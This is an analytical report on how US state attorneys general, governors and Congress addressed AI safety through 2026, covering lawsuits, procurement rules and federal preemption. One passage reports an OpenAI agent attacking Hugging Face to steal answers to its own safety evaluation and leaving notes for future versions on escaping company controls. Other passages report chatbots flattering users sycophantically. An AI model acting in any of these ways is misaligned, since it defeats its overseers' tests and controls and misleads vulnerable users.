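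A second letter, dated December 9, was much more detailed and went to the same 13 companies. Two Republican and two Democratic attorneys general led the group of 42 that signed it, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025). The attorneys general of California and Texas did not sign. The signers objected to "sycophantic" outputs, which flatter or agree with users to win their approval, and "delusional" outputs, which are false or misleading, including a chatbot's claims to be a real person.

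The full text, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2025), connected chatbots to the suicides of two teenagers, a murder-suicide in Connecticut, poisonings, and hospitalizations for psychosis. It partly blamed a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so the model can learn to agree even when the user is wrong or unwell.

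The attorneys general made 16 demands and gave the companies until January 16, 2026, to commit to them. Among other things, companies were to:

- test models for sycophantic and delusional outputs before release, and publish the results
- submit to outside audits that state and federal regulators could review
- let academics and civil society groups test models before release and publish their findings without the company's approval
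- keep a public log of incidents and set response times, such as 24 hours for high-risk outputs
- notify users who had seen potentially harmful outputs
- recall a product if they could not stop the dangerous outputs
- keep decisions about safety separate from efforts to raise revenue.

Some of these demands went further than any frontier AI law then in force. California's legislators had removed outside audits from SB 53 three months earlier, and the incident reports that the law requires are confidential. However, the letter's "incidents" are mostly harmful conversations, while SB 53 covers events such as the theft of a model. The demands on incident logs closely match a list that Georgetown Law (2025) had published a month before, so the attorneys general may not have drafted all the demands themselves.

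No statute required most of these safeguards, but the attorneys general argued that companies without them might be breaking existing laws on defective products, warnings, unfair practices and children's privacy. They also suggested that some conversations, such as those encouraging a user to commit violence, might be crimes. A court would still have to accept these arguments.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* pointed out that joint letters have no legal force but do document that a company was warned. That record can matter because penalties in many states depend on whether a company broke the law knowingly. Any lawsuit may come years later. Gizmodo cited a 2017 letter in which 37 attorneys general warned insurers about opioids, and West Virginia sued an insurer over seemingly related issues only in December 2025.

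### Nine states sue OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings and deceiving users, according to Fischer in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies on the state's deceptive and unfair trade practices act and on public nuisance law. It seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable and also names the nonprofit foundation that controls the company.

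Much of the complaint concerns advertising. OpenAI's advertisements showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and manage people's health care, and Uthmeier alleges that they did not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. He contrasts the advertisements with a study in which AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, made errors in about 45% of their answers about world events.

OpenAI has reasonable defenses on this point. Altman's description of one model as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" is the kind of boast that courts often treat as puffery, an exaggeration that no reasonable buyer takes literally. ChatGPT also tells users on screen that it can make mistakes. The state has a better case over OpenAI's assurances to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, because those are specific enough to prove false and parents can't easily check them.

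Uthmeier wrote that he was bringing no federal claims. A defendant can usually move a case to federal court if the complaint relies on federal law, so leaving those claims out makes it easier to keep the case in Florida state court.

On October 14, eight more attorneys general, from Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. All but Arizona's are Republicans. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe when it was harmful. They cite dangerous medical advice, encouragement of violence and suicide, and safeguards that users could easily get around. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

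One allegation bears directly on frontier AI. The states say OpenAI created a false appearance of safety, in part through its unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. If a court agreed, developers would have to be more careful with their voluntary safety promises. They might also make fewer of them, which SB 53 also gives them an incentive to do.

The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted policies that applied to the whole industry. It has a point, because an injunction against OpenAI would not bind its competitors. But a ruling that its safety claims were deceptive would warn other companies that make similar claims.

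In August, after the first suit, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger safeguards and parental controls. The states can claim some credit, since Florida had sued and the New York and California investigation had become public two months before. But dozens of private lawsuits were seeking similar changes, so OpenAI might have made them anyway.

Nine state courts will consider many of the same claims, so OpenAI could win in Arkansas and lose in Arizona on nearly the same facts. James and California Attorney General Rob Bonta, both Democrats, have not joined these suits. Bonta has been investigating xAI over sexualized images that people made with its Grok chatbot.

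### Character.AI and the limits of voluntary changes

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, including some that present themselves as therapists. Several states began investigating the company after a 2024 lawsuit alleged that its chatbots had sexually exploited a child and contributed to his suicide. The states found potential violations of consumer-protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Kentucky sued the company separately.

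Character.AI voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features, then went bankrupt. On October 14, 2026, a bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the restrictions were incomplete and that a buyer of the business could reverse them. A buyer could also acquire years of private conversations about users' mental health. The states asked for protections in any sale and reserved the right to challenge one.

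A settlement reached before the bankruptcy could have included terms for a future buyer. Bankruptcy also weakens the threat of a fine, because a state generally has to wait with other creditors to collect any money. The state can still sue a bankrupt company to stop illegal conduct.

### Using consumer law against dangerous tests

In August 2026, 15 Republican attorneys general applied consumer law to a frontier safety incident, OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. In a letter to OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they said the company's agent had taken more than 17,000 hostile actions to steal the answers to its own safety evaluation. They argued that OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection, data-privacy and other laws.

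The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve 11 kinds of records, including notes that an agent had apparently left for future versions of itself on how to escape the company's controls. They warned that destroying evidence could lead to court sanctions, and they demanded that OpenAI protect employees who reported wrongdoing.

They also asked OpenAI to stop testing models' ability to carry out advanced cyberattacks until it could show that the testing was safe. That was a reasonable response to a test that had escaped, but developers use these tests to find out how dangerous a model is. If a company halted them for long while it kept training models, it would know less about the dangers of those models. Requiring better isolation for the tests would reduce the risk without losing that information.

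Consumer law doesn't fit this kind of incident well. Hugging Face was the victim of a break-in, and OpenAI had not sold it a faulty product. A state can argue that OpenAI misled its customers about its safety practices, or that careless testing is itself an unfair practice. Iowa's October lawsuit included a separate claim about testing autonomous agents, so the state's courts may have to decide how far the law extends. New York's duty to protect businesses should make such a case easier to bring there.

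Consumer protection law is a worse fit for a catastrophe that has not happened. Suppose a company is training a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. It has not released the model, so it has no customers for it, and it has made no claims about it. A state could still argue that the work is likely to cause substantial injury, but it would have to persuade a judge on a question that experts disagree about. The state would also have to know that the model existed, and disclosure laws such as SB 53 can help with that.

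### Free speech and federal immunity

The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, so the states' claims about OpenAI's promises to parents are fairly safe from a free-speech defense. Claims about what ChatGPT told its users are more vulnerable to that defense. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to two readers who became seriously ill after relying on its mushroom guide. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot's bad medical advice deserves the same protection. A state could reply that every reader of a book gets the same text, while a chatbot tailors its answers to each user, often using what that user has told it before.

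One ruling favored the second view. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech and let most of the claims proceed. The mother of the boy whose death prompted the states' investigation had brought the suit. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

Companies may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It applies to civil suits by states as well as private ones. If a Facebook user posts dangerous medical advice, Section 230 usually protects Meta. It probably gives less protection to OpenAI when ChatGPT writes the advice, because the law does not cover content that a company helped to create. The answer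 is less clear when a chatbot quotes a website word for word.

Neither defense would help OpenAI much against Iowa's claim about agent testing. Breaking into a computer is not speech, and the claim concerns the company's own conduct rather than anything a user posted.

### A task force and specialist units

Attorneys general have also tried working with the companies. Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force* described a bipartisan group led by Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, a Democrat, and Derek Brown of Utah, a Republican, with OpenAI and Microsoft as partners. The task force is meant to develop "basic safeguards", keep attorneys general informed about AI and give them a standing forum. It can draw on the companies' knowledge, but developers that help write the safeguards have an interest in keeping them mild. The partnership did not stop Brown from signing the letter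 that threatened OpenAI over Hugging Face.

Large states are also hiring specialists. In 2025, Bonta announced plans to recruit an AI expert and "investigative technologists," according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025). An investigator with technical training is more likely to know which test results to request and to notice when a company has left some out.

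James went further on November 17, 2026, by creating a permanent AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit. Its head, Cristy Phillips, previously worked in the office's Economic Justice Division. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reported that the unit will propose policies and provide technical expertise for investigations across the office. It will also help enforce laws that require chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thinking, restrict harmful features for children and ban the distribution of intimate images altered with AI.

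In September, James had invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a confidential portal, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Their tips could alert the state to a danger before anyone is hurt.

The new unit will also lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, so the same lawyers will handle both chatbot and frontier safety cases. Records a company hands over in an investigation of a teenager's suicide could also show that it ignored its own safety framework.

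## State purchasing rules for AI

A state that buys AI can set its terms before it pays, whereas an attorney general usually sues after a product has hurt somebody. A governor can set many of these terms without a new law. California's rules for AI vendors came from an executive order that Newsom signed in September 2023, and in March 2026 he asked agencies to recommend tougher ones. Other governors have banned the use of a product they distrusted on government devices.

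### Why a governor can set terms for sellers

A governor can order executive agencies to prefer vendors with certain safeguards without a new statute, because the governor runs those agencies and they already choose what to buy. Such an order affects only companies that want the state's business.

The Constitution also gives states more freedom as customers than as regulators. Since the 1970s, the Supreme Court has held that the dormant Commerce Clause mostly does not restrict a state when it buys or sells in a market. California would therefore face less legal risk if it demanded test results only from companies that want a state contract than if it demanded them from every developer.

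Federal law limits a state's power to regulate companies through its purchasing. Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labor law. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court held that federal law overrode this policy because the state was punishing companies for conduct unrelated to its purchases. A condition on the product a state is buying is therefore less likely to be overridden than a condition on everything the seller does.

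A governor's direct control is also limited to the executive branch. The *Artificial Intelligence Introduction* in California's State Administrative Manual places colleges, universities and offices headed by constitutional officers, such as the attorney general, outside it.

### California's first buying rules

In 2023, Newsom ordered agencies to try out generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code, and to identify its risks. The order led to guidelines for buying and using AI, staff training and several pilot projects, according to the State of California.

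The manual set out a procedure for applying the guidelines. The version in force in February 2025 required every state information technology contract to make the vendor disclose in writing whether it would supply generative AI or use it for important parts of the work. Before awarding a contract, a department had to rate the AI's risk as low, moderate or high, though some routine purchases were exempt.

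If a health department wanted a chatbot to help staff decide benefit claims and rated it high-risk, the department had to consult the state's technology department before signing a contract. It also had to check how the vendor protected data and reduced bias, require incident reports and activity logs, and obtain documents on how the vendor had trained the model, including where the training data came from.

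Some of these terms require more than SB 53, which does not make developers disclose the sources of their training data and covers only four kinds of incident. But the risk rating depends largely on how the state will use the product. A model that could help someone design a dangerous virus might count as a low-risk purchase if a department only used it to summarize meetings. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) calls procurement the "first line of defense for responsible AI in the public sector." That fits rules like California's, which protect the state's data and the people who use its services but do much less about what the same model does for other customers.

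The rules also work only if departments recognize which systems are risky. In 2025, state officials reported that they never used automated systems to make important decisions about people's lives. A year later, the state admitted to using high-risk AI, including systems it had failed to report, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). A separate law required those reports, but a department that overlooks a high-risk system it already uses could easily misjudge one it is about to buy.

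### The March 2026 order

Newsom signed a second purchasing order on March 30, 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. When the company refused to drop those limits, the Pentagon labeled it a supply chain risk, which kept it out of certain military contracts. In *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order*, Newsom's office presented the order as a contrast with Washington and promised to "raise the bar" for AI companies that want the state's business.

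#### What sellers may have to certify

The text is milder. The California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) gave two departments 120 days, until July 28, to recommend certifications that "may be incorporated" into state contracting. A vendor would attest to its safeguards against misuse and explain them. The order lists three subjects but lets the departments add others:

- illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent
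- models that show harmful bias, or whose makers lack a way to reduce it
- violations of civil rights and liberties, including free speech, voting rights, and protections against unlawful discrimination, detention and surveillance.

California's order sets no standard for AI vendors and does not commit the state to adopting one. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* overstated its effect when it argued that vendors "must meet the standard or lose access" to the California market. The law firm Ropes & Gray more accurately called the order "legally modest in its ambition" in *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026). The order also does not tell agencies to reopen existing contracts, as the law firm Akin noted in *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026).

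The three subjects do not include weapons of mass destruction or loss of control over a model, the main concerns of SB 53. The departments could add them under the order's general reference to public safety. Even then, vendors would only have to "attest to and explain" their safeguards, so a vendor could satisfy the state with weak ones, much as a developer can write an undemanding safety framework under SB 53.

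A certification would still have some legal force. Under California's False Claims Act, the state can recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly lies to get paid. If a vendor certified that it blocked sexual images of children when its own tests had shown otherwise, the state could have a strong case.

Vendors may also face different demands from federal buyers. In July 2025 Trump told federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and politically neutral, Fredly reported in *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse*. That need not conflict with California's interest in bias, since a model that scores benefit applicants lower because of their race would probably fail both tests. The two would conflict if California asked vendors to adjust a model's answers in a way that federal officials considered ideological.

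#### Suppliers that Washington calls a security risk

The order also tells California's chief information security officer to review any new federal decision to label a company a supply chain risk. If the officer finds the label "improper," the state must issue guidance so that agencies can easily keep buying from the company. The order does not define "improper," and courts have disagreed about such labels. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon's label was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel label issued under a different rule. The majority thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to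 refuse national-security work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The review would have limited effect. A Pentagon label governs defense work and does not stop a state from buying the company's products, so California's guidance would mainly reassure cautious purchasing officers. The guidance could not restore federal business. The order also covers only new labels, and Anthropic had received its letter by March 5, more than three weeks before Newsom signed.

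California Governor Gavin Newsom did not wait for a review before announcing a deal on June 29 that lets every state agency, city and county buy Claude at half price. The state's technology chief told Politico that the federal label had not come up in the negotiations, according to The Next Web's *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026).

#### What the agencies have delivered

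The Claude deal is the clearest result of the March order, which also directed agencies to give employees access to approved AI tools. The California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) describes a new central portal where departments can buy Claude without negotiating their own contracts. The Department of Technology and the Office of Emergency Services already use Claude to find and fix security flaws in state software.

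The recommendations on certifications, due in July, did not appear to be public by early December 2026, and neither did the guidance on labeling AI-generated images due the same day. Newsom's safety order in September listed what the 2023 order had produced but mentioned only the aims of the March order. The departments may still have met the deadline, since they had to send the recommendations to the governor but did not have to publish them. Vendors have nothing new to sign until the state adopts a certification.

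The California Governor's Office's announcement of the deal, *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (2026), mentions a discount, free training and technical help, but no new safety condition for Anthropic. StateScoop reported that agencies will judge each use of Claude under the state's existing AI policies. The central portal would make safety conditions easier to impose, since a single agreement could set them for every department that buys through it.

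### Bans on DeepSeek

Three governors acted much faster in early 2025. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivaled leading American ones, and its free chatbot app became one of the most downloaded in the United States. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas banned the app from government devices on January 31, along with several other apps tied to China. Hochul followed in New York on February 10, and Youngkin in Virginia a day later.

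All three governors warned that DeepSeek could pass data to the Chinese government, and Hochul also cited censorship. Her ban covered devices and networks managed by the state's technology office, while Youngkin's covered state devices and state-run networks. None of the bans stopped private citizens or companies from using DeepSeek.

The bans show little about whether the model is safe. A state can ban an app because of who owns it and where it sends data, without testing whether it will help someone make a weapon. DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so a company in Texas could run a copy on its own servers and send nothing to China. This would address the governors' main worry, but the model would keep any dangerous capabilities it has. An American chatbot that stored its data in Ohio could be just as dangerous, and none of these bans would have covered it.

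A ban is also politically easier than a safety law, because it places no burden on American developers. Youngkin vetoed HB 2094 six weeks after banning DeepSeek, and Hochul later had most of the RAISE Act's stricter duties removed. These decisions were consistent with the governors' bans, since keeping a foreign app away from state files is a much narrower job than regulating an industry. The bans are therefore weak evidence of how willing either governor was to impose safety duties on American developers.

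The bans probably did little to change DeepSeek's conduct either. The company gave its app away, so it lost few, if any, sales to the three states, and the governors did not offer to lift the bans if it improved its safeguards.

### Whether purchasing terms change what developers do

Supporters of purchasing rules expect them to influence products far beyond state government. Pillsbury's *California Executive Order N-5-26* predicts that California's terms will affect companies' AI policies nationally and perhaps worldwide. The terms could have this effect because the state mostly buys the same products as everyone else. The California Department of Technology's *Options for Acquiring GenAI Productivity Tools* (2025) describes generative AI productivity tools as off-the-shelf software with limited customization. A developer that improved a safeguard to win a state contract might therefore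 give the improvement to all its customers.

There is no clear evidence yet that any state's purchasing terms have changed how a frontier developer behaves, so their influence is still only a forecast. California's own accounts of its purchasing orders and the Claude deal do not name a developer that changed a model, a test or a safety policy to win the state's business.

State contracts may be too small for purchasing terms to have much influence on frontier developers. The state's announcement did not give a total value for the Claude agreement, but if California bought 200,000 licenses at $20 a month each, it would pay $48 million a year. That is less than 10% of the revenue of a company that barely qualifies as a large developer under SB 53, and a far smaller share for Anthropic or OpenAI, which each earn billions. Purchasing terms should have more influence on a small company that sells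 mainly to governments, but such a company is unlikely to train frontier models.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best evidence of what a large customer can make a frontier developer do. The Pentagon has a far bigger budget than any state agency and threatened much more than the loss of one contract, yet Anthropic did not give in. The comparison is imperfect because the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove safeguards it cared about, while California may ask for safeguards most vendors already claim to have. Vendors will readily agree to such terms but will change little as a result. To change what a developer does, the state would have to ask for something new, such as letting an outside assessor test the model, and the developer would have to want the contract enough to agree.

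Purchasing can also give a developer influence over the state. The Office of Emergency Services uses Claude to protect its software and also receives Anthropic's incident reports under SB 53. The Government Operations Agency, whose secretary praised Claude when Newsom announced the deal, will set the criteria for the outside organizations that assess frontier models. An agency that relies on a company's product has a reason to avoid conflict with that company, though this is not evidence of favoritism. Having different officials handle the contract and the safety reports would help.

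### Purchasing under a federal override

State purchasing rules may matter more if Congress overrides other state AI laws. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws called for a federal law that would displace many of them but exempt state governments' own procurement and use of AI. If Congress passed such a law, California might lose the power to make every large developer publish a safety framework but keep the ability to ask for one from companies seeking state contracts. The order does not bind Congress, which could override state purchasing rules too.

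Contract terms would be a weak substitute for SB 53, because a developer could avoid them by not selling to the state. They could also conflict with the rule from *Gould*. If California required vendors to follow an overridden safety law in all their business, a court might well decide that the state was still regulating the industry. The state could much more easily defend a right to see the test results for the model it is buying.

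## The federal effort to override state AI laws

A federal law could override most of what states have done about frontier AI. Republicans in Congress and President Trump began seeking one in May 2025 but had not succeeded by early December 2026. California's SB 53 was still in force, and the New York and Illinois laws were due to take effect on schedule. The first federal proposal would have blocked state rules without replacing them. By late 2026, members of both parties were drafting bills stricter in some ways than any state's law, and they disagreed mainly about whether states should be allowed to go further.

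### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's main budget bill. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like other technology. A state could still have prosecuted someone who used a chatbot to commit fraud, but it could not have required developers to publish a safety framework. The House passed the bill on May 22 by a vote of 215 to 214.

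Republicans were using a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, but only if each provision has a real effect on federal spending or revenue. A ban on state laws has little such effect, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on broadband money. Under the later Senate version, a state that wanted part of a new $500 million fund would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws. The fund would have been added to the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42 billion federal program to build internet networks. California could in theory have refused the money and kept its rules, but Democrats on the committee argued that the wording also put at risk broadband money states already expected.

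State officials of both parties objected. Forty attorneys general asked Congress on May 16 to reject the moratorium because it would wipe out state protections against known harms and offer no federal ones. Seventeen Republican governors asked Senate Majority Leader John Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson on June 27 to remove it from the budget bill. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led the group. The governors supported the rest of the bill, so their letter was hard to dismiss as an attack on the president.

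Republicans held 53 Senate seats and could lose only three votes. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was one of the doubters, partly because her state had a law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for artists, but she abandoned the deal a day later and moved to strike the whole provision. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

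That margin overstates the opposition. Once the compromise failed, senators had no reason to defend a provision that was going to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The governors' letter came only four days before the vote, after several Republican senators had already objected. But the 17 signers were nearly two-thirds of Republican governors, and their support made it much safer for a Republican senator to break with party leaders. The governors probably mattered a good deal, though Blackburn's change of mind was the immediate cause of the defeat.

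The defeat turned attention back to the states. Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote that month that very different state laws could create the patchwork the moratorium's supporters feared, while similar laws could become the basis for a shared standard. On frontier AI, states have come closer to a shared standard than to a patchwork.

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, circulating new language to stop states from enforcing AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). House leaders hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill but gave up in early December. Trump signed an executive order a few days later.

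### The executive order of December 2025

A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order of December 11, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), told federal agencies to use their own powers against state AI laws until Congress set a "minimally burdensome national standard." It argued that 50 different sets of rules were hard on start-ups, that some states made companies build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulated beyond their borders. The objection about bias does not apply to the frontier laws, which have no rules on what a model may output about race or politics. The objection about start-ups barely applies, since those laws put their heaviest duties on large companies.

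#### Lawsuits

The order gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force had the firmest legal basis of the order's measures, because the Justice Department can already sue states. But it has to persuade a judge that a state law is invalid.

A law like SB 53 would be difficult to challenge in court. The order suggests arguing that existing federal regulations preempt state laws, but there are hardly any federal regulations on catastrophic AI risk for SB 53 to conflict with. It also suggests arguing that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The Court rejected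 the idea that a state law is invalid simply because it changes how companies operate elsewhere. SB 53 also treats developers inside and outside California alike. A First Amendment challenge to the law's publication requirements might do better, though probably not by much.

The department's first intervention was against an easier target, the Colorado discrimination law named in the order. The judge paused that case without ruling.

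#### The Commerce list and broadband money

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include any law that made a model alter truthful outputs, or that forced companies to disclose information in a way that violated the Constitution. A law on the list would remain valid, but the Commerce Department was to make the state ineligible for BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after a state has paid to build its broadband networks. The Trump administration had cut construction costs under the program, which left roughly $20 billion unspent.

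Other agencies were to consider similar conditions for their discretionary grants. A state with a listed law could keep such a grant if it signed a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant lasted. For example, California might have had to stop enforcing SB 53 for three years to keep a three-year research grant.

Congress can attach conditions to federal money if they are clear and related to the purpose of the grant. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold some highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. But an agency can impose only the conditions that Congress has authorized. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a very similar broadband condition five months before Trump signed the order, so a state that lost money would have a strong argument that the department had exceeded its powers. Apparently because of this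 risk, the order applies the broadband penalty only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law."

The penalty has apparently had little direct effect so far. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reviewed the year's main attempts to override state AI laws, describing the order itself, a White House proposal and a draft statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It did not mention any state that had lost broadband money, or a Commerce list, which the department needs before it can penalize states.

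#### The two commissions

The order also directed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to start considering a federal reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard would most directly affect SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which are largely reporting laws. The chairman's 90-day deadline starts only when the Commerce Department publishes its list, so a delay at Commerce also holds up the FCC.

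Even if the FCC adopted a standard, courts might strike it down. Congress created the commission to regulate communications by wire and radio, and has given it no clear authority over companies that train AI models. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court struck down the commission's attempt to block all state net neutrality laws because the commission had not shown it had the authority to do so.

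The FTC's part of the plan rested on the federal ban on deceptive business practices. If a state made a lender change an accurate credit score to reduce a racial disparity, for example, then under the order's theory the state would be forcing the lender to deceive people, so federal law would override the state's. The FTC was supposed to issue a policy statement by March 11, but it did not vote until July 1, and then only to seek comments on a draft. Broadband Breakfast reported that under the draft, federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's where the two conflict.

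EPIC, a privacy group, has opposed each of these federal measures and replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law." A court could still find a conflict between state and federal law, but it would have to decide that itself, because a policy statement does not bind courts. The draft also came after Colorado had repealed its 2024 law in May. The theory would not work against the frontier laws, which require companies to report their test results but not to change a model's answers.

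#### The proposal to Congress

The White House sent Congress its legislative recommendations on March 20, 2026. Under the December order, the White House could not use them to propose overriding otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centers, or rules on states' own purchase and use of AI. The child safety exception covers many of the laws that Republican-led states most want to keep. EPIC called the recommendations "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems." They have no legal effect unless Congress enacts them.

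The order did not stop Democratic governors from signing frontier AI laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July. Trump had more influence over legislators in his own party.

### Pressure on Republican states

Some Republican legislators wanted frontier AI laws in their own states. Phillips-Robins and Singer describe a 2025 bill by Michigan House Republican Sarah Lightner that would have required safety protocols, whistleblower protection and an annual outside audit. The sharpest conflict with the White House was in Utah.

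Representative Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had worked at Google, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act early in 2026. It would have made frontier developers publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks and protecting children, and it would have protected whistleblowers. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leaders that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable," according to Axios. The legislature adjourned in March without passing it.

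Many bills fail in Utah's 45-day session, so it is hard to be sure that the White House stopped this one. But the timing fits, and the objection left Fiefia with little to negotiate over, whereas he could have changed a deadline or a penalty if federal officials had objected to one. To stop the bill, the White House only had to persuade a few legislative leaders not to bring it to a vote, which did not require any of the legal arguments in the December order.

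The legislature never sent the bill to Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, who did not seem likely to block it. He had signed a 2024 law that makes some businesses tell customers when they are dealing with AI, and a 2025 law on mental health chatbots. He had also argued that states should protect children and families while the country pursued leadership in AI.

Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida opposed Trump's approach more openly. In December 2025 he said that an executive order could not preempt a state law, though Congress could. He had just proposed an "AI bill of rights" that would give parents more control over their children's use of chatbots, stop chatbots from posing as licensed therapists, and limit what residents pay for data centers. None of these proposals would have required frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks.

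The Florida Senate passed much of DeSantis's plan in March 2026, but the House ended its regular session without voting on it. House leaders preferred to leave AI to the federal government, even though much of the plan concerned child safety, which the White House had said it would leave to the states. Florida's attorney general did not need new legislation to act, and sued OpenAI in June under existing consumer law.

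Unlike Newsom, Hochul and Polis, DeSantis wanted more regulation than his state's House would pass. The president can therefore affect state policy without winning a lawsuit, but mainly in states where legislative leaders value his support.

### Congress turns to federal rules

The White House became more worried about frontier AI in 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, traced the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. Until then, he wrote, Trump officials had mostly dismissed such risks and focused on preempting state safety laws.

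In June, Trump signed an order creating voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reported. Later that month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. Although the administration opposed state rules, it was now deciding which models people could use, with no statute written for that purpose.

Members of Congress also began to propose federal duties for developers. Their proposals have differed more on what should happen to state laws than on what developers must do.

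| Proposal | Main federal duties | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | Blocks most AI laws for ten years |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Safety frameworks and audits | Blocks laws on developing models for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Audits, independent verification, emergency orders | Blocks new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports |
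| Senate talks, September 2026 | Duty of care; government could block a release | Overrides state AI laws |
| FRONTIER Act update, November 2026 | Revised text still to come | Stricter state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Frameworks, incident reports, emergency orders | Stricter state laws survive |

#### The June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of their Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4. Its safety provisions closely follow California's SB 53. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish a framework on catastrophic risk, defined by the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as in California. The maximum penalty would be $1 million a day, much higher than California's.

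The draft would have blocked for three years any state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, but not laws on how people use or deploy one. Incident-reporting requirements are harder to classify. If a model escaped from its developer during an internal test, a duty to report it would probably count as regulating development. If the model escaped after release, a state could argue that the duty regulated deployment.

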